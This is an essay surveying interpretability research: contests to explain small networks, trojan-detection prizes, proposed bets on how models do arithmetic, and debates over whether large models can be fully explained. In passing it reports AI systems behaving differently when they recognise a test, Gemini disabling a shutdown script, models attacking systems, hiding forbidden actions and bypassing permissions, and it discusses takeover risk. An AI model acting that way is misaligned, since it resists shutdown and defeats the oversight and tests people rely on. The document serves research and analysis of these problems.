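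Some market questions can't produce a useful answer. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* resolves YES once there is a consensus that the problem is completely solved, and otherwise stays open indefinitely. Its price therefore doesn't measure progress, as the title suggests it will, and a trader who thinks GPT-2 is 30% understood has no way to express that. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, people in prediction markets lose otherwise sound bets on such details so often that there is now a slang word for them.

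### Casper's image challenge

A contest can avoid some of these problems if the organiser hides an answer for others to find. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published two trained networks and challenged people to recover the rule he had used to label their training data. He thought researchers in the field too often chose models and tasks that suited their methods, so he gave them a problem they had not chosen. He and Neel Nanda offered $1,500 in charity donations as prizes.

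One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Casper had chosen the labels by comparing each image with a particular picture of the digit 1 and adding up the differences between their pixels. Images with a small or large total got the label 1, and those with a medium total got 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. In a layer of 200 neurons, they found 48 that detected the picture and 31 that detected the same picture with black and white reversed. The other 121 did nothing useful. If either group of detectors was active enough, the network answered 1. In a causal scrubbing test of this explanation, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

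Their formula for the rule wasn't literally Casper's. They multiplied the pixels of the two images, after subtracting one half from each pixel of the reference picture, and added up the results. But if every pixel $c$ of the reference picture is either 0 or 1, the two formulas are equivalent:

$$\sum |x-c| = \sum c \;-\; 2\sum x\,(c-\tfrac12)$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image $x$, so an image with a medium difference from the picture always has a medium value of their score. A judge who insisted on the exact formula would have rejected a correct answer.

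Casper called this a clear win for the field in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. His one regret was publishing the reference picture as a hint. With its help, one person found the rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network. So finding the right answer in such a contest doesn't prove that someone used or needed interpretability.

### Casper's transformer challenge

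The other network was a one-layer transformer that read two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. Casper had trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs. The hidden rule calculates a score, starting from zero:

1. Add 3 if $x^2 < 200\sqrt{y}$.
2. Subtract 2 if $y^2 < 600\sqrt{x}$.
3. Round $x^{1.5}$ down, divide by 8, add the remainder, and subtract 5.
4. Add 5.5 if $x+y<133$ and the score so far is below −3.
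5. Output 0 if the score is negative and 1 if it isn't.

The third step makes the labels change irregularly from one value of $x$ to the next. For $x$ = 10, 11 and 12, it adds 2, −1 and −4 to the score. When $y$ is 50, the final scores are 5, 2 and −1, so the labels are 1, 1 and 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network hadn't learned this rule. The network was right on 98.6% of all pairs, but they thought it had mostly memorised the shapes that the labels form on a grid of $x$ and $y$, and filled in the gaps. Each number adds an amount along two directions in the residual stream, and the network answers 1 when both totals pass a threshold. The network still gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time when they froze the attention weights at their averages, and they expected to find nothing interesting in the attention heads. In a scrubbing test of the two-threshold account, accuracy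 fell only from 98.6% to about 94%.

Strictly, they had failed, because the challenge was to recover the rule. Casper could have refused the prize, but he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because he thought the explanation was thorough and the rule probably impossible to recover from the network. He also took the result as evidence against the hope that networks generally learn neat programs. If networks often interpolate between examples instead, he argued, researchers should expect little progress in fully explaining realistic models.

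A few months later, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* argued that the same network had a coherent algorithm after all. For any fixed $x$, the labels follow one of six patterns as $y$ increases, such as all 0, or 0 up to some cutoff and then 1. The network looks up the pattern for $x$ and checks which side of the cutoff $y$ is on.

Different neurons push the answer towards 0 or 1 for small values of $y$, large ones, or all of them. Four neurons, deliberately chosen from 1,024, reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. The author also disagreed about attention. With all eight heads frozen at their averages, agreement with the original network was 92.9%, as before. Unfreezing one particular head raised it to 97.1%, and unfreezing a second raised it to 98.9%. The author suspects that these heads pass on a noisy version of $y$. That would help explain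 why the network makes mistakes near the cutoffs, which Casper had considered an open question.

The attention result is the strongest part of this analysis because it contradicts a specific expectation in the earlier one. The rest is less conclusive. The author hand-built a second transformer that labels every pair correctly using a similar method, but this shows only that a transformer could work that way. The author was unsure whether the account was even partly correct, and later suggested that the network might use the row patterns but find the cutoffs by interpolation. The two accounts would then be less opposed than they seem.

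Casper found the new analysis compelling too and offered another $500, so he ended up rewarding two different explanations of one small network. He knew the rule behind the labels but couldn't infer from it what the network had learned, so he had to judge the explanations by the same kinds of evidence that researchers disagree about elsewhere. The later analyst pointed out that if the earlier explanation was wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to detect the error. Both explanations could also pass a test without either being the only one that fits, as the networks trained on logic gates showed.

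### Later prizes and puzzles

Later organisers mostly chose tasks that they could score without judging an explanation. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* reports on a competition that ended in March 2024. The organisers had planted "trojans" (hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong answer) in an image classifier. In one part, with a $4,000 prize, entrants produced images meant to reveal 12 of the triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. One of the four entries beat the previous record of 49% correct (guessing would give 12.5%). In another part, entrants had to find four secret triggers by any means, and two of the five teams found all four. The organisers knew the right answers because they had planted the triggers, but finding a trigger doesn't require knowing how the network detects it.

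Alejandro Acelas designed three challenges that a program scores automatically, modelled on the "capture the flag" contests that train people in computer security. In each, the entrant has to use an explanation to do something:

- **Repair a network.** One attention head of a network that recognises palindromes has lost its weights, and the entrant must set new ones by hand.
- **Predict what it does on longer inputs.** The entrant may run a network only on sums of one- and two-digit binary numbers, then has to predict its answers for numbers of up to seven digits. The network does a slightly different task on the longer inputs, so assuming that it simply adds won't work.
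- **Find hidden behaviours.** A network departs from its usual behaviour on fewer than one in 100,000 inputs, according to five hidden patterns.

The prediction task is the best template for settling a dispute about algorithms, because two explanations that agree on every short input can still get different scores, and nobody has to judge which is more convincing.

Other puzzles serve mainly as training. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series inspired by earlier ones from Callum McDougall, includes networks that count the different symbols in a list or find the largest number. ARC's AlgZoo sets a harder standard, since entrants must estimate a network's accuracy from its weights. All of these networks are tiny, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

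### Studies that opponents design together

The two sides of a dispute can also agree on an experiment and have someone else run it, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Unlike a puzzle, it can address a question whose answer nobody knows. Consciousness research is the closest precedent for disputes about algorithms, because its rival theories are also about how a complicated system works inside.

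In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that someone would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023. They had not agreed on a precise threshold, so settling the bet depended mainly on Koch's willingness to admit he had lost.

By then, supporters of two leading theories of consciousness had agreed to a joint test. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a network is connected, and its supporters expect to find it mainly in the back of the brain. The two sides specified in advance what each theory predicted, and researchers without a stake in either measured the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at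 images.

The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Some of each theory's predictions held up, but each theory also failed on an important point. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but they didn't. The burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when the image disappeared was mostly missing. Supporters of each theory stood by it and offered explanations for the failures.

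So the study didn't produce a winner, but the failed predictions were harder to dismiss because both sides had accepted them as fair before seeing the data. The study also shows why the plan needs to cover the possibility that both sides are wrong.

A similar study of a language model would be much easier to run, because two laboratories can use identical copies of an open model, repeat the same forward pass exactly, and change any value inside it. But one side can also secretly run the experiment before agreeing to a bet on it, which would make the bet unfair even though the experiment would still be a valid test.

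### What a decidable bet needs

Each of the earlier bets and contests would have been easier to judge with one or more of these:

1. **A named model and task.** "A language model" leaves it open which one, and a result about GPT-J may not apply to Claude.
2. **Rival algorithms that predict different results for the same intervention.** If they predict only the same answers to ordinary questions, no result can favour either.
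3. **A threshold.** Both sides should know before the experiment which numbers would count as a win.
4. **A judge with no stake in the answer.** Selling one's shares isn't enough if one has publicly predicted the outcome.
5. **A rule for "neither".** The model may use a mixture, or a method that nobody has thought of.

Addition is a good subject for a bet, because researchers still disagree about how models combine the last digits of two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that models use rotation, as in the Clock algorithm, but they may instead use averaging, as in the Pizza algorithm. Researchers could bet on which method Llama-3.1-8B uses, since Feucht and colleagues have found neurons in that model that write the sum onto circles.

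In 34 + 54 = 88, both numbers are at 144° on the circle of period 10, the position for a last digit of 4. An experimenter could replace the first number's point on this circle with the point for 39 and leave the rest of the model's activity unchanged. The last digits would then be 9 and 4, which lie on opposite sides of the circle and add to 13. If the model rotates, the arrow it produces for the sum should turn from 8 to 3 and keep its length. If it averages, the two points cancel and the arrow should shrink to almost nothing.

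The bet should depend on the arrow and not on the model's final answer, because the circles with periods 2 and 5 could still supply the right last digit. The main measurement would be

$$R=\frac{\text{average length when the last digits are 5 apart}}{\text{average length when the last digits are equal}}$$

Both averages would come from runs with a swap, so that any damage from swapping affects them equally. $R$ should be 1 under rotation and 0 under averaging.

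| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Model and task | Llama-3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in one fixed format |
| Check on the swap | When the swapped digits are one apart, the arrow must point to the new last digit at least 80% of the time, or the bet is void |
| Rotation wins | $R$ is at least 0.8, and removing any neuron that writes to this circle changes the arrow for at least half of the 100 digit pairs |
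| Averaging wins | $R$ is at most 0.2 |
| Neither wins | Any other result; both sides keep their money |
| Judge | A researcher outside both camps, who develops the code on half of the sums, publishes it, and then runs it once on the other half |

The check matters because a failed swap would make $R$ meaningless. Neither side has a reason to object to the check, since both methods predict a strong arrow when the digits are one apart. Rotation has an extra condition because a table of memorised digit pairs could also write arrows of equal length, but removing one entry from such a table would affect only the pairs that use it. The condition is a rough safeguard, and someone who believed in a table would want to negotiate a better one, with a prediction of its own.

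The numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are arbitrary. The bet would settle a small question about the last digits of sums in one open model. The same bet about Claude would require Anthropic to run the experiment or give the judge access to the weights.

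## Do researchers still expect a full account of a large model?

Two of the field's leading teams no longer make a full account of a large model their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's did the same a year later. Some critics had long considered the aim mistaken. A few groups still pursue it.

The debate is hard to follow because people tend to merge three questions: whether a full account of a large model is possible, whether producing one is practical, and whether making AI safe requires one. Each question calls for different evidence. For example, if researchers can make a model safer without knowing how it works, they may not need a full account, but one could still be possible.

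### How much would it have to explain?

An earlier form of the dispute appears in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from when GPT-4 was the model to explain. The sceptics argued, as others have about autoencoders, that recovering a high percentage of a model's performance can be misleading because weaker models already predict text quite well. They roughly estimated that GPT-3.5 achieved 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a baseline that uses little more than word frequencies. An explanation that recovered 98% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover nothing that GPT-3.5 couldn't do, so they wanted explanations to recover around 99%.

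No example came close to a full account. The defender's best was a single attention head in GPT-2 small, which lowers the scores of words the model would otherwise copy. A simple account of this head recovered 77% of its effect on ordinary text, and a more specific one recovered 30% to 40%.

The defender thought a 99% explanation was unrealistic, because models are probably made up of many dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways. The defender admitted being notably less optimistic if the field really needed such an explanation. But a partial explanation might still be useful. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 might also lie in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets something right, and researchers could study those directly.

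The 99% figure applies to an account of the whole model. A claim about one algorithm, such as the one Haiku uses to count characters, only has to explain the behaviour in question.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. They still consider it one bet among several, but think that most additional researchers would achieve more by working on practical safety problems. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

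The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still had large errors that showed no sign of going away. Self-repair made ablation results hard to interpret, and models trained to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to build at frontier scale.

The models have also changed, and now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns. An attribution graph covers the prediction of one token, but an agent's decision may depend on thousands of forward passes, with a token randomly sampled after each one. Even a perfect account of a single pass would leave much of how the agent reached its decision unexplained.

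The team now starts with a safety problem, looks for a "proxy task" (an objective test on current models that tracks progress on the problem), and tries the simplest methods first. One of its examples comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers there took a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

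In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded, without needing to examine its internals, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

These successes don't identify an algorithm. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet's activations reveals little about how Sonnet recognises a test. The team's point is partly that an incomplete understanding was enough.

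The team still uses probes and steering and still values sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. It would also welcome reverse engineering that beat simpler methods on a proxy task. It no longer accepts a smaller reconstruction error as a sign of progress, because nobody knows how small the error has to be.

### Anthropic's change, a year later

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more hopeful. In a 2025 essay, he described the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

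In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly been trying to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, namely catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science, including research that describes models at higher levels than their components.

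Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people want to know why. The answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

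*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt vector accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, though in tests they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped show that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention this.

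A description of this kind supports a claim about what the model represents, but it doesn't give the steps that lead from one representation to the next. Attribution graphs were meant to supply those steps.

### Is a full account possible?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the aim was wrong from the start. They describe a language model as a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. For example, meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

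They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to work with, perhaps a paragraph, must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could fully explain the model, the model itself could presumably be far smaller.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. One of their examples is the saliency map, which is supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. In a 2020 study, the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the classifier's layers with random values. Their other examples include the months of work on Chinchilla and the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent", although their list leaves out Anthropic's circuit tracing, published two months earlier.

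They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped develop. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Anthropic did much the same when it subtracted a direction from Sonnet.

The size of a large model is a strong reason to doubt that one person could hold an account of the whole model in mind, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could do so for one behaviour. Haiku's method of breaking lines, for example, can be described in four steps, because the rest of the model is there for everything else it does.

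The best reply to doubts about explaining a whole model is that the explanation doesn't have to be short, or even readable. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by the new executive director of the Alignment Research Center, describes a plan to find explanations automatically and use them to predict what a model will do. If a computer finds the explanation and makes the prediction, the explanation doesn't have to fit in a person's short-term memory.

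The director argues from mathematics and physics that such explanations exist. Suppose you expect a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and it succeeds 99% of the time. In essentially every case like this, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to match the result. A neural network may be far more complicated than these systems, but that doesn't make it a different kind of thing.

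This plan is also closer to meteorology than Hendrycks and Hiscott's comparison suggests. ARC wants to work out how statistical properties of a computation change from step to step, much as a forecaster calculates how pressure and temperature change. Forecasters can ignore individual molecules because physics supplies laws for pressure and temperature, but nobody has comparable laws for language models.

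### Could anyone afford it?

ARC's riskier assumption is that a search similar to gradient descent, which finds a model's algorithms during training, could find the explanations without much more effort. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of this at less than 50%. It gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers unnecessary. If the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

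The evidence so far isn't encouraging. ARC's AlgZoo includes a network with 432 parameters that researchers failed to explain despite substantial effort, while frontier models may have trillions. But people did most of that work by hand, and ARC is now hiring someone to automate its research with language models.

Researchers at Goodfire are trying to reduce the effort in a different way. If most neurons have one main function, as they report, researchers can trace circuits without first training a transcoder, and AI agents can describe the neurons. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company also tried Anthropic's method on a mechanism that researchers already understood, so the result can be checked. Even if describing neurons took little effort, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together, which is harder.

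### A test of tools that read activations

If current tools explain a model's behaviour, they should help someone predict what it will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with a system called CHIVE. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural-language autoencoders.

CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts. In one case, a program contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. When an AI agent renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

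The agent tried about 10 to 15 such edits for each behaviour. From the results, the researchers wrote claims that a particular edit would make a large difference. A claim was true if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims weren't easy to spot, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

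A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some runs it could also call a tool up to five times to read Gemma's activations. The table shows how much each tool changed the agent's score on 1,294 claims, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Tool | What the agent receives | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Answers to its questions about the activations in a chosen passage | −0.005 |
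| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description of the activations at each chosen token | −0.012 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features at each chosen token, with labels | −0.005 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

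The agent did use the tools' output. In the `randomNum` case, a description of Gemma's activations mentioned "a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent guess that the names were the cause. Other outputs missed the relevant information or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools usually identified both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the conversation. It needed to know how they were connected. For claims where the edit did matter, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated such a connection only 0.6% of the time.

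The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. In those models, the secret appears in the activations but not in the conversation, so an agent can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour, however, is usually in the prompt.

The study provides very little evidence about circuit analysis because it didn't test any. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching, since an agent that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also didn't try attribution graphs. They suggest that activations alone may not contain the causal connection, in which case a tool would need the weights or a circuit. The connection may also be present in the activations, with current tools failing to reveal it.

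Attribution graphs show which features influenced which others, and researchers can compute them without altering the original forward pass. A later version of the study could include them. They might fail as well, because Anthropic gained satisfying insight from them on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

CHIVE's explanations also don't describe algorithms. The finding that parameter names mislead Gemma, for example, doesn't explain how Gemma works out the range of a function. An agent could correctly predict the effect of every edit without identifying any of the steps inside the model.

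### Does safety work need a full account?

Google DeepMind's examples show that some safety work doesn't need a full account of the model, at least with current models. *Returning to ARC* focuses on future models, and gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. A model might, for example, tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. Someone who knew why the model had been truthful could predict when it would stop. The case for seeking a full account doesn't depend on expecting to succeed. ARC's director thinks its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover only slightly, say from 20% to 19.6%, but considers that a good return for a small organisation.

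In the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that asking for results within ten years steers people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risk.

Safety work also needs different amounts of understanding for different claims. In its published safety assessments, Anthropic has stated, for example, that a model saw bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without seeing it as legitimate. They regard activation-reading tools as only suggestive evidence for such claims, which researchers would ideally test by changing the prompt or the activations.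 A circuit for that one behaviour might also help, but an account of the rest of the model isn't necessary.

Showing that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive is much harder, because the tendency could be in whatever the explanation leaves out. Some researchers had hoped to do this by listing all of a model's features and checking that none was deceptive. Even the defender of the field in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* was pessimistic about that plan and thought it would need an explanation something like 99.9% complete.
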